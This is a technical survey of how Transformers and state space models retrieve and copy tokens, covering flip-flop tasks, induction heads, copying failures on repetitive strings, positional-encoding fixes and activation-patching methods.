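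TRA's perfect score did not fully extend to a harder version of the task, in which the model must return the symbol before or after the first or last occurrence of a trigger symbol. Trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on sequences of 51 to 500, TRA answered 99.84% to 100% of the questions about the last occurrence correctly. For the first occurrence, it scored 95.64% on the symbol after the trigger and 98.97% on the symbol before it. Its built-in preference for recent tokens suits the original flip-flop task better than this one.

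### State space models and an undo instruction

State space models keep a running state, as an LSTM does, but process long inputs efficiently in parallel during training. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, describe one layer's update as

h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Here h_t is the state after token t, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A is a gate that determines how much of the old state to keep, and B is what the token adds.

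They prove that two such layers can solve flip-flop strings of any length with limited numerical precision. The first layer stores the latest instruction, so the second layer receives each bit together with the instruction before it. If the instruction was a write, the second layer sets A to 0 and B to the new bit, which replaces the old one. Otherwise it sets A to 1 and B to 0, which keeps the old bit. In `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r`, the state becomes 0 at the second symbol, changes to 1 at the sixth and stays there until the read. Older writes can't interfere because the layers don't compare scores across earlier positions.

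That advantage applies to keeping a small state up to date. As Sarrof and colleagues point out, Transformers are better at copying whole strings.

A trained state space model doesn't necessarily learn the exact solution either. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained Mamba-2 models with only 16 dimensions on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. The two-layer model answered every read correctly in 99.05% of the test strings, and the one-layer model did so in 96.25%. These results aren't directly comparable with the LSTM's perfect score, because the models were very small and were tested on longer strings than they were trained on.

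Zhou then added an undo instruction that removes the latest write and restores the bit before it. After write 1, write 0, write 1 and undo, memory holds 0 again. The model must now keep a history of writes instead of only the latest bit. The two-layer model was right on 98.55% of ordinary strings and 87.35% of longer ones. On a stress test of eleven writes followed by ten undos, all within the training length, its accuracy fell to 41.10%, which is worse than guessing.

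Zhou explains this with a shortcut in which the model treats undo as "flip the current bit," which works only when the last two writes differ. For example, after write 1, write 1 and undo, the shortcut gives 0 instead of 1. In 38.04% of 552 correctly answered strings, the answer was sensitive to changes in bits that an undo had already removed, which supports this explanation. Only 2.17% showed signs that the model had lost access to older bits, so Zhou attributes the problem to retrieval rather than storage.

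The shortcut can't fully explain the stress test result, though. Flipping a bit ten times gives back the bit from the last write. If the written bits are random, that matches the correct answer half the time, so the expected accuracy would be 50%, not 41.10%. Zhou used only one random seed. Zhou also didn't test a Transformer, so it's unclear whether the failure is specific to state space models.

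### A possible cause of hallucinations

Liu and colleagues suspect that errors like these also occur in large language models. They hypothesize that attention glitches cause some "closed-domain hallucinations," in which a model contradicts information in its input. They don't extend this hypothesis to false statements about the wider world, which may have unrelated causes.

A language model doing addition could depend on an internal flip-flop. In right-to-left addition of two numbers, a column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry of 1, and a column whose digits sum to 8 or less always produces a carry of 0. Both kinds of column act as writes. A column whose digits sum to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives, so it acts as an ignore.

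In May 2023, GPT-4 got three digits wrong when asked to add 9991999919909993 and 6109199190990097. Each wrong digit is the one you get by leaving out the carry into that column, and each missing carry had to pass through at least one column that summed to 9. A failed flip-flop lookup would produce this pattern. But Liu and colleagues picked sums that the model got wrong, and we can't tell from the answer alone how the model computed it.

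They also translated flip-flop strings into English. "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off" were the writes, "Bob eats a banana" and "Bob eats an apple" were the ignores, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". They tested five language models released before mid-2023, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 500 strings at each length. Larger models generally did better, but all five did worse on longer strings. The models had to infer the rules from an example in the prompt, so some errors may have come from misunderstanding the task.

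Liu and colleagues give several reasons why they couldn't test the hypothesis itself. A flip-flop string has one correct answer and a known rule for finding it, but in ordinary text it is often unclear what the model should retrieve. Researchers would also have to decide whether a single head, a group of heads or the whole model performs the lookup. They don't have enough control over the training data of large models to easily tell whether an error comes from a faulty lookup or from gaps in what the model learned.

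Other explanations of hallucination don't involve attention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to statistical pressures in training and to tests that reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. This account fits errors about facts missing from the input, so it and the glitch hypothesis could both be true.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared language models with and without attention more directly. It matched five Pythia models, which are Transformers, with Mamba models, which have no attention, of similar size and trained on the same data. The researchers inserted a false statement into a text, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, and asked the models about it. With 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the false answer in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. When asked 200 difficult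 factual questions without any text, each model got 3 right.

So replacing attention changed how the models used their input but had little visible effect on what they could recall. Sadi and colleagues treat repeating the planted statement as an error because it is false. But in their worked examples they asked the models to answer only from the text, and by that standard repeating the statement was a successful lookup. Pythia retrieved the planted answer more reliably than Mamba did, whereas an attention glitch would have made Pythia miss it.

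## Copying by matching the preceding text, and its failure on repeated text

A model usually copies a passage by matching the text it has just written against earlier text to find each next token. This works well unless phrases recur often, because the recent text then matches more than one earlier place. In 2026, two research groups found that leading language models often miscopy highly repetitive strings, some only a few hundred characters long.

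### The induction circuit

Suppose the input is `7 K 2 M 7`. `K` came after the first `7`, so `K` is a good guess for what comes after the second. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of `K` now holds two pieces of information: its own token is `K`, and its predecessor is `7`.
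2. At the second `7`, a head in a later layer forms a query that fits any position whose predecessor is `7`. Its keys come from the record that the early head left, so `K` gets the highest score.
3. The later head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of `K`.

The early head is a previous-token head, and the later one is an induction head. The induction head can match one token and copy another because its key and value come from different parts of the same residual stream.

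Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021, in two-layer models that had attention but no MLPs. They tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English couldn't help. Their one-layer models had no induction heads, because in a single layer the key at `K` carries no information about its neighbour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in the same short period early in training when the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small attention-only models greatly weakened this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Some large models also have looser versions of the circuit, such as the fuzzy induction that researchers have traced in Claude Haiku 3.5.

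Many words consist of several tokens, and a model can copy such a word in two ways. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and retrieve a representation of its meaning. Concept heads contribute to tasks that depend on a word's meaning, such as translating it. Ablating the token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Strings like `0 1 1 0`, serial numbers and random passwords have no meaning to retrieve, so copying them presumably depends on the token heads alone.

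### Several matches, one correct source

Suppose an induction head gives a score of 10 to every position whose preceding token matches the current token, and 0 to every other position. Among 1,000 positions, a single match gets about 96% of the attention weight, but four matches get about 25% each, and sharpening the attention still leaves their weights equal.

Matching more of the preceding tokens can distinguish the candidates. In Jelassi and colleagues' two-layer construction, the first layer records the last n tokens at each position, and the second layer finds the same n tokens in the source. The construction copies any string in which no run of n tokens occurs twice.

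For random strings, a small n is enough. A random string of 300 lowercase letters has about 44,000 pairs of starting positions, and each pair has a 1 in 26⁴ (about 1 in 457,000) chance of beginning with the same four letters, so the expected number of repeated four-letter runs is about 0.1. A random string of 1,000 bits needs n = 26 to bring the expected number below 0.01. The length of random string that such a model can copy grows exponentially with n. By contrast, Jelassi and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed-size state, such as a state space model, can't copy random strings that contain more information than its state can hold.

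The assumption fails on repetitive strings. For example, repeating `0 1 1` four times and flipping the ninth bit gives `0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1`. If the model has correctly copied the first eight bits, `0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1`, the next bit should be 0.

| Last bits written | Where they end in the source | Next bit there |
|---|---|---|
| `0 1` | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| `1 0 1` | 5, 8 | 1, 0 |
| `0 1 1 0 1` | 5, 8 | 1, 0 |
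| `1 0 1 1 0 1` | 8 | 0 |

If a head matches two bits and divides its weight equally among the matching positions, three quarters of the weight goes to the wrong answer. Matching three, four or five bits produces a tie, and the head must match six to single out position 8. The head can also attend to bits the model has already written, which can add more misleading matches.

If a string repeats with period q until its first irregular token at position t, the head has to match t − q tokens to predict that token correctly. For example, if the period is 4 and the first irregular token is at position 900, the head has to match 896 tokens.

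Copying by position avoids this problem. If three marker tokens separate the source from the copy, the correct bit is always n + 2 positions back, where n is now the source length. RoPE makes it easy to attend a fixed distance back, but n changes from one input to the next.

### Tests on large models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues gave three copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. A copy counted as correct only if every element was right.

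- **Recursive binary strings of 128 to 4,095 bits.** Each string starts as a single bit. The generator then repeatedly writes the current string, a random bit and the current string again. For example, `0` becomes `0 1 0` and then `0 1 0 0 0 1 0`.
- **Unbalanced strings over the same range of lengths.** Each symbol is `a` with a probability of 95% and `b` otherwise.
- **Lists of 200 to 500 numbers.** The model has to turn comma-separated readings from a simulated physical signal, such as a triangle wave, into a Python list. The readings repeat every 2 to 10 values.

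Every model failed on a substantial share of inputs far below its length limit. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%. The binary tasks used symbols that each model's tokenizer treats as single tokens, so the errors there don't come from awkward token boundaries.

Exact-match scoring counts a whole copy as wrong if one token is wrong, so even these low scores could result from very few errors per token. The number lists repeat exactly, so a match that covers a full period always gives the right next value until the list ends. A model that copies by context should therefore fail mainly by stopping too early or too late, but exact-match scoring doesn't distinguish these errors from wrong values.

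To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues fixed the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters and then flipped each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus became less accurate as more of the blocks survived intact, even though those strings had fewer irregular letters (about 20 at a flip rate of 2%, compared with about 250 at 25%). Context matching predicts this, because when flips are rarer, a model has to match a longer stretch of text to locate one.

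Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with lowercase letters. They asked models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter.

Qwen3.5, with its thinking mode off, gave the clearest examples. When asked to copy 300 `b`s, it produced 79,984 characters, almost exactly four for each of the 20,000 tokens it was allowed, so it may have stopped only because it reached the limit. Another copy of 300 letters ended early. The model also returned nothing in 28% of the trials with a single repeated letter and in 17% of those with moderately repetitive strings, but never with random letters. Attending to the wrong position wouldn't obviously produce an empty reply, so context matching may not explain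 every failure.

Most of these tests let the models do little or no reasoning before answering. Wen and colleagues turned thinking off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. Guo and colleagues also tried medium settings for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The two studies tested models of the same generation and included none released later in 2026.

### What small models learn

The tests show how large models behave when text repeats, but not what computation produces the errors. Both groups studied that computation using proofs and small Transformers they trained themselves.

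Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer Transformer can copy every binary string of up to five bits if its attention scores depend on position only through relative distance. This result covers RoPE, ALiBi and models without positional encoding. In a single layer, an attention score can depend only on two tokens and the distance between them, but the distance to the correct bit depends on the string's length, which neither token encodes.

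A two-layer Transformer with RoPE can copy by position. The first layer can compute each token's position relative to the markers around the source, and the second can use these positions to align the copy with the source. If ρ bounds the overall size of the weights, such a model can copy all strings up to a length of order ρ² / log ρ. As with flip-flops, a failure to copy by position must therefore come from the solution that training produces.

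Models trained on uniformly random strings of up to 100 bits copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on unbalanced strings, in which most bits are the same. This is expected if the models copy by matching the preceding bits, because short matches are much more often ambiguous in unbalanced strings. Models trained on unbalanced strings copied every type of string nearly perfectly within the training lengths, but this ability did not extend to longer strings with any of the standard positional encodings.

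The attention maps of a small two-layer RoPE model suggest that it copies using a mixture of methods. The model miscopied one 100-bit string, a length within its training range. In the first layer, some attention on this string went to the markers around the source, which could indicate its position, and some went a fixed distance back. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct source bits but also, at regular intervals, to wrong bits nearby. On a string longer than those in training, the attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down.

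Wen and colleagues conclude that the model combines counting from the markers, which fails on longer inputs, with matching local text, which fails when text repeats. This explanation fits both kinds of error, but the attention maps alone don't prove it. A previous-token head attends a fixed distance back in the first step of induction, but a head could also do this for other reasons. Removing each pattern and checking which errors appear would be a stronger test.

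Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Only 10% of the training strings were random, while 10% consisted of a single letter and 80% were made of blocks of repeated letters. The models still had trouble with repetition close to the maximum training length. The table gives the average percentage of perfect copies, including the end marker, over three runs. The last row is a smaller, two-layer model that the researchers designed themselves.

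| Positional encoding | Random | Moderately repetitive | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Value rotation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Jelassi and colleagues introduced Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some heads to the last few tokens and so favours matching short stretches of text. Its drop from 100% to 21.5% is expected from this kind of matching. The three RoPE runs differ widely for a single letter, which their average does not show.

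### Losing count in a run of one letter

When the source is a single letter repeated L times, every match gives the right letter. The model can go wrong only by failing to stop after exactly L letters. Guo and colleagues prove that a certain class of Transformers, however wide, can't stop correctly on long runs.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, position enters the model only as a number added to the attention scores, and this number is constant beyond some distance. Second, the model stores numbers in p bits, adds the softmax terms from left to right, and rounds after each addition. Third, the run is longer than a threshold that depends on the number of layers and on p.

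Rounding causes this failure. With three significant digits, adding 1 repeatedly reaches 1,000 and stays there, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. Similarly, once a run is long enough, one more identical letter no longer changes the sums inside a head. Each layer then passes identical vectors to the next, so the final logits stop changing too. If the model correctly writes the last `b` of the copy, it has the same logits at the next step, so it writes another `b` and continues until it reaches its length limit. Otherwise, it makes an error before completing the copy.

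For a model without positional encoding, the threshold is D × 2^p tokens, where D is the number of layers. With six layers, that is 1,536 tokens at 8 bits and 393,216 tokens at 16 bits. Saturation could begin sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also applies to Hard-ALiBi with limited windows and to a version of ALiBi that computes its penalty by repeated addition, but not to RoPE.

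Qwen3.5 produced an endless run of `b`s, which looks like the failure in the theorem, but it did so on only 300 letters. The small RoPE models also failed on single-letter strings, although the proof doesn't cover them. If addition were exact, a model could in principle keep counting, because each extra letter slightly reduces the attention on the start marker. Large models may therefore lose count in a different way from the one the theorem describes.

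### Giving the model a position it can use

Both groups responded by changing how position enters the model. Wen and colleagues' method, 2D-RoPE, arranges text in a grid, giving each token a row number, which increases after every line break, and a column number, which restarts at zero. Half of each head's dimensions rotate with the row and half with the column. When the source and the copy are on separate lines, the correct source token is always a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the string. One layer can then copy using position alone.

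After training on strings of up to 100 bits, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied strings a thousand times as long without error, and 12-layer models copied strings a hundred times as long. The researchers then trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and fine-tuned them to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models.

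| Encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions, at 45.9% and 46.8%. This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-5.5 and competing models, which weren't trained specifically for the task. Qwen3-8B still made copying errors after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone didn't solve the problem.

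2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. Replacing the break between source and copy with an asterisk removed most of the method's advantage on longer strings. A version that learns where rows begin still worked on small copying tasks, but it has not yet been scaled up to large language models.

Guo and colleagues instead put position into the value vectors. Without this, every letter in a run of identical letters has the same value vector, so a head's output is the same however it divides its attention weight among them. Their method rotates the value at position j backward by j steps and the head's output at position t forward by t steps. The value from position j is therefore rotated by t − j steps in the final output, which is the distance between the two positions.

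If a head attends only to the marker at the start of the copy, its output moves like a clock hand, one step for each token written. If the output repeats every 5 tokens, it gives the number of tokens written modulo 5. Combining different prime periods identifies much larger counts. By the Chinese remainder theorem, periods of 5 and 7 together distinguish every count below 35. For example, 23 is the only count in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7.

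The copying then takes two steps:

1. The first layer gives each source token its distance from the start of the source and each copied token its distance from the start of the copy.
2. After k copied tokens, the second layer moves the hands forward by one step and retrieves the source token whose hands match, which is number k + 1. If the copy is complete, the match is the marker at the end of the source, and the model stops.

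In the `b a n a n a` example, a model that has written `b a n a` has a count of 4, so it retrieves token 5, `n`, without comparing any letters. For any sufficiently large maximum length N, a two-layer model of this kind can copy all strings of length up to N and stop correctly. The number of bits it needs grows only with log log N, and the number of heads grows with log N / log log N.

The trained version had four heads in its first layer, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005. It learned from strings of up to 2,000 letters and copied every test string in that range perfectly. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, it copied 98.0% of random strings, 99.6% of moderately repetitive ones and 99.8% of single-letter ones. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on moderately repetitive ones.

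That collapse is strong evidence about the mechanism because the design predicts the length at which it should occur. Beyond a length of 5,005, two positions can have identical hands, and a model that relies on the hands can't tell them apart. The researchers checked each prediction after giving the model the correct preceding text. When only perfect copies count, this is equivalent to letting the model generate the string itself, always taking its top choice, because a single mistake fails the string either way.

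A control experiment shows that copying depends on where position enters the model, as well as on the periods. When Guo and colleagues used the same four periods to rotate queries and keys, the model made no perfect copies at 2,000 letters. On strings of one repeated letter, it got every letter right but never predicted the end of the string. They haven't yet tested value rotation in a general language model, where it might interfere with what the values mean.

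### Errors and direction in pretrained language models

In *Born a Transformer* (2025), Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues studied copying in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of spaced letters and digits up to 50 tokens long almost perfectly, even with repeats, and copied passages from recent research papers without error. To get longer text with few clues from meaning, the researchers shuffled lorem ipsum, a Latin-like filler text, into paragraphs of about 500 tokens.

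The researchers called a token ambiguous if it was followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. They then aligned each copy with its source and marked every point where the copy went from correct to wrong. Almost all errors began at an ambiguous token. Some were small, but others grew into long insertions from which the model never recovered. The researchers found no other pattern in the errors.

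A model that copies by matching the preceding text should make mistakes at ambiguous tokens. The result is weaker evidence for this explanation if ambiguous tokens were common. If 80% of tokens were ambiguous, 80% of randomly placed errors would start at one. An ambiguous token doesn't always lead to an error, because the tokens before it often show which continuation is correct. Most didn't lead to one, and the analysis doesn't explain why particular ones did. For strings that must be exact, Veitsman and colleagues suggest letting the model use a copy-and-paste tool.

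The models were also better at returning the token after a given one than the token before it, and better at copying forwards than backwards. This held for every model, prompt style and length tested, including prompts that contained only examples and never mentioned left or right. In a more practical task, the Llama models listed the commits in a software project's history almost perfectly in the original order but less accurately in reverse. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that newer models, both open and closed, were much worse at finding items by counting backwards than forwards. Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line piece of code.

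Architecture alone shouldn't produce this asymmetry, because backward retrieval needs only a small change to the induction circuit. Suppose the task is to return the token before the earlier `K` in `7 K 2 M K`. A previous-token head has already recorded `7` at the earlier `K`. A later head can match the final `K` to the earlier one and copy the recorded `7` instead of `K` itself. Veitsman and colleagues call this later head an anti-induction head. Induction and anti-induction heads are both types of retrieval head.

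Their ablations provide the most direct evidence here about mechanisms in pretrained language models. Removing the induction heads severely damaged forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, while removing the anti-induction heads did the reverse. The induction heads were stronger than the anti-induction heads in the pretrained models, probably because training on ordinary text rewards predicting what comes next far more than recalling what came before. These ablations used strings without repeated tokens, so they show which heads copying depends on but not what those heads do when there are several possible matches.

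Fine-tuning can remove the difference in accuracy between forward and backward copying. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It reached 100% accuracy at copying strings without repeats in both directions, and at finding the neighbour of a token's first occurrence. Accuracy dropped for copying strings with repeats and for finding the neighbour of a token's last occurrence, which is essentially the flip-flop task. These results match a theory of which tasks Transformers can learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. The theory's proofs cover models with absolute positions or none, and only experiments support it for RoPE.

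## Tracing by intervention: which heads and layers carry the answer

An attention map shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. Removing the head, as in the ablations of induction heads, can test this. Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, is more selective. It runs the model on one input and replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect and the patch changes the answer, the patched value carried some of that difference.

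### Swapping one head's output

These two flip-flop strings differ only in the bit of the second write:

- Clean: `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r`, where the answer is 1
- Corrupted: `w 0 i 1 w 0 i 0 r`, where the answer is 0

The labels are customary, although both strings are ordinary inputs. To test whether a particular head carries the bit to the read:

1. Run the model on the clean string and save the head's output at `r`.
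2. Run it on the corrupted string.
3. Run it on the corrupted string again, but overwrite the head's output at `r` with the saved one and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference in the three runs, which here is the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0.

The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

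Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit difference is +6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and +3 in the patched run. The recovery is (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75. Repeating this for every head and position maps where the model carries the information that differs between the clean and corrupted runs.

Recoveries don't have to add up to 1. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched single heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02 by itself. Others also had positive scores, and a head in layer 10 had a strongly negative one, which means its clean output pushed the model away from the clean answer.

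### What the paired input can reveal

Patching between the two strings above can't reveal every part of the lookup. In the two-layer construction for flip-flops, layer 1 flags the writes and layer 2 attends to the latest flag. Both strings have writes in the same places, so the flags and attention weights are the same in both runs. So patching the layer-1 head has no effect at any position, even though the lookup would fail without it.

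We can find the components that determine where the model attends by changing an instruction instead of a bit. Changing the second write to an ignore gives `w 0 i 1 i 1 i 0 r`, whose answer is 0. Layer 1 flags position 6 in the clean run but not in the corrupted one. Copying the clean flag into the corrupted run makes layer 2 attend to position 6 and return 1. Changing a bit tests what the model copies (the OV circuit), while changing an instruction tests where it attends (the QK circuit).

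*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that handle language. A result holds only for the kind of pair tested, and a rare failure may have no obvious second prompt to compare it with.

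Ablation doesn't need a paired input, but its replacement value may not be neutral. In the two-layer construction, the layer-2 head outputs 0 when the stored bit is 0, so zeroing it has no effect on half of all reads and reverses the answer on the other half. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports another objection, that replacing activations with zeros or averages can take a model too far from any state it would actually reach.

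### Restoring a signal and destroying it

The procedure above puts a clean value into a corrupted run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two can give very different results.

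Suppose heads A and B both output the bit, and later layers produce the answer 1 if either head outputs 1. Both heads output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either head alone in the corrupted run brings back the answer 1, but destroying either one alone in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still outputs 1. A researcher who only destroyed one signal at a time would conclude that neither head matters. If the later layers instead needed both heads to output 1, destroying either head would change the answer, but restoring only one would not bring it back.

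| How the heads combine | Restore A alone | Destroy A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | Answer returns to 1 | Answer stays 1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | Answer stays 0 | Answer changes to 0 |

OR-like pairs occur in real models, for example when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

Restoring a late component can also hide the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring components one at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps, whereas destroying them one at a time finds the head, the neuron and both input words. For the same reason, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Weight Patching* that a component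 that looks critical may only collect or amplify a signal that originated elsewhere.

### Choosing a metric

Logit difference suits patching because each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its effect on the logits is roughly additive. Equal changes in logit difference can produce very different changes in probability. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 increases the probability of the right answer by less than 2 percentage points, but raising it from −1 to +1 increases the probability by 46 points. Accuracy is coarser still, since a patch that moves the difference from −6 to −1 has a recovery of 0.42 but doesn't change accuracy, because the answer is still wrong.

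Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can also mislead. A patch that damages the model so that it gives 0 and 1 equal logits moves the difference from −6 to 0. The recovery is then 0.5, even if the patch carried no information about the bit. They recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

### Cutting a single path

Patching a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Path patching limits the change to one of them. In the flip-flop construction, we could give the clean flag only to the keys of the layer-2 head and leave everything else corrupted. If the answer returns to 1, the flag works by changing where that head attends. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can also show whether a head affects the output only through a second head, or directly while the second head amplifies the signal.

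Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another, and its effect depends on whether the cut comes before or after softmax. In the three-position example with "write 0", "write 1" and "read", the weights were 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. Setting the score of "write 1" to minus infinity before softmax redistributes its weight to the other positions, so the obsolete "write 0" now gets 73%. The head's output falls from +0.730 to −0.731, a confident wrong answer. Setting the weight of "write 1" to zero after softmax leaves the other weights unchanged and gives an output of −0.114. The first method therefore combines two effects, the loss of the right bit and extra attention to the wrong one.

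### Which layers copy a name

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of intervention to study how Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, copies a name from its prompt. They chose 100 names, mostly of famous people. Half were one token long, such as "Einstein", and half were two, such as "Emily Dickinson". They put each name into five templates, including "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" They classified each answer as the exact name, an inexact name for the same person, a wrong name, no name or malformed text.

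Their first method, which they call genie-in-a-bottle, lets only a chosen window of layers retrieve the name. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the residual stream at the name's position.
2. In a second run, insert the saved vector where the window starts, and save the residual stream at the last position where the window ends.
3. Run a control prompt, with an unrelated token in place of the name. Insert the second saved vector at the last position where the window ends, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

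The surrounding tokens, which He and colleagues call context tokens, can't attend to the name in any of these runs, so they can't pass it on.

Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never produced the name or an inexact version of it. Windows in the second half did, and the best 12-layer windows came close to full success. Windows of 8 and 10 layers did much worse around layer 24. The results suggest two separate groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end.

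The second method, attention lobotomy, knocks out attention weights after the softmax. He et al. blocked only attention to the name, in windows of eight neighbouring layers. Blocking it in the first half of the model caused few or no failures. The most damaging windows were just past the middle and at the end, but blocking attention near layer 24 caused almost no failures in four of the five templates.

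He and colleagues describe the two groups as both necessary and sufficient. The group around layer 20 is necessary in the sense that many answers fail when it loses access to the name in an otherwise intact model. Copying is still possible without that group, because a 12-layer window near the end worked well without it. The two experiments also used different examples. For the first method, He and colleagues used only the single-token names and dropped every case in which cutting off the context tokens already produced a wrong name or malformed text, which left four templates.

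Early layers seem to help less directly. The first method normally blocks attention to the name's position outside the window. When He and colleagues allowed it again, success generally rose, even though the position held an unrelated token. They conclude that early attention to that position helps later layers retrieve the name. Alternatively, blocking attention in so many layers may disturb the model in other ways, and allowing it again may remove some of the disturbance.

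### Why the surrounding tokens matter

He and colleagues then stopped the context tokens from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to everything. Almost half of the answers were inexact, such as "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". The model could still identify the person but often didn't reproduce the exact tokens, which fits the distinction between copying a word's tokens and retrieving its meaning. Some of these errors are mild, since "J. R. R. Tolkien" contains the requested name.

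In two templates, many answers were wrong altogether. When asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse". In these templates, the last position also attended much less to the name in late layers. When its original attention to the name was restored, the model produced an exact or inexact version of the name in almost every case. So the context tokens affected the answer by influencing where the last position attended in late layers. Allowing the context tokens to attend to the name in only two layers greatly improved exact copying, and layers 5 and 6 worked best.

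The context tokens generally didn't store the name. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, almost all answers were wrong. Adding a correct description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced more correct answers. Wrong descriptions didn't help, and "a human" helped very little. He et al. conclude that a close and accurate description can store the name, because "a physicist" alone doesn't identify one person. But a model that guessed a famous physicist would also get "Einstein" right sometimes, and the wrong and vague descriptions would help it less. Showing the model the description without the name would test this.

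These results come from tests of one base model, mostly on famous names, so copying a serial number may depend on different layers. The experiments also locate layers and paths rather than individual heads. Because the interventions caused the failures, they don't explain why an intact model occasionally miscopies.

### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which soon becomes too expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component has the value a in one run and a′ in the other, and M is the logit difference, the estimate is

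estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a gives the change in M for a very small change in a. Estimating the effect of every component takes one run on each input and one backward pass. The method assumes that the gradient stays the same from a to a′.

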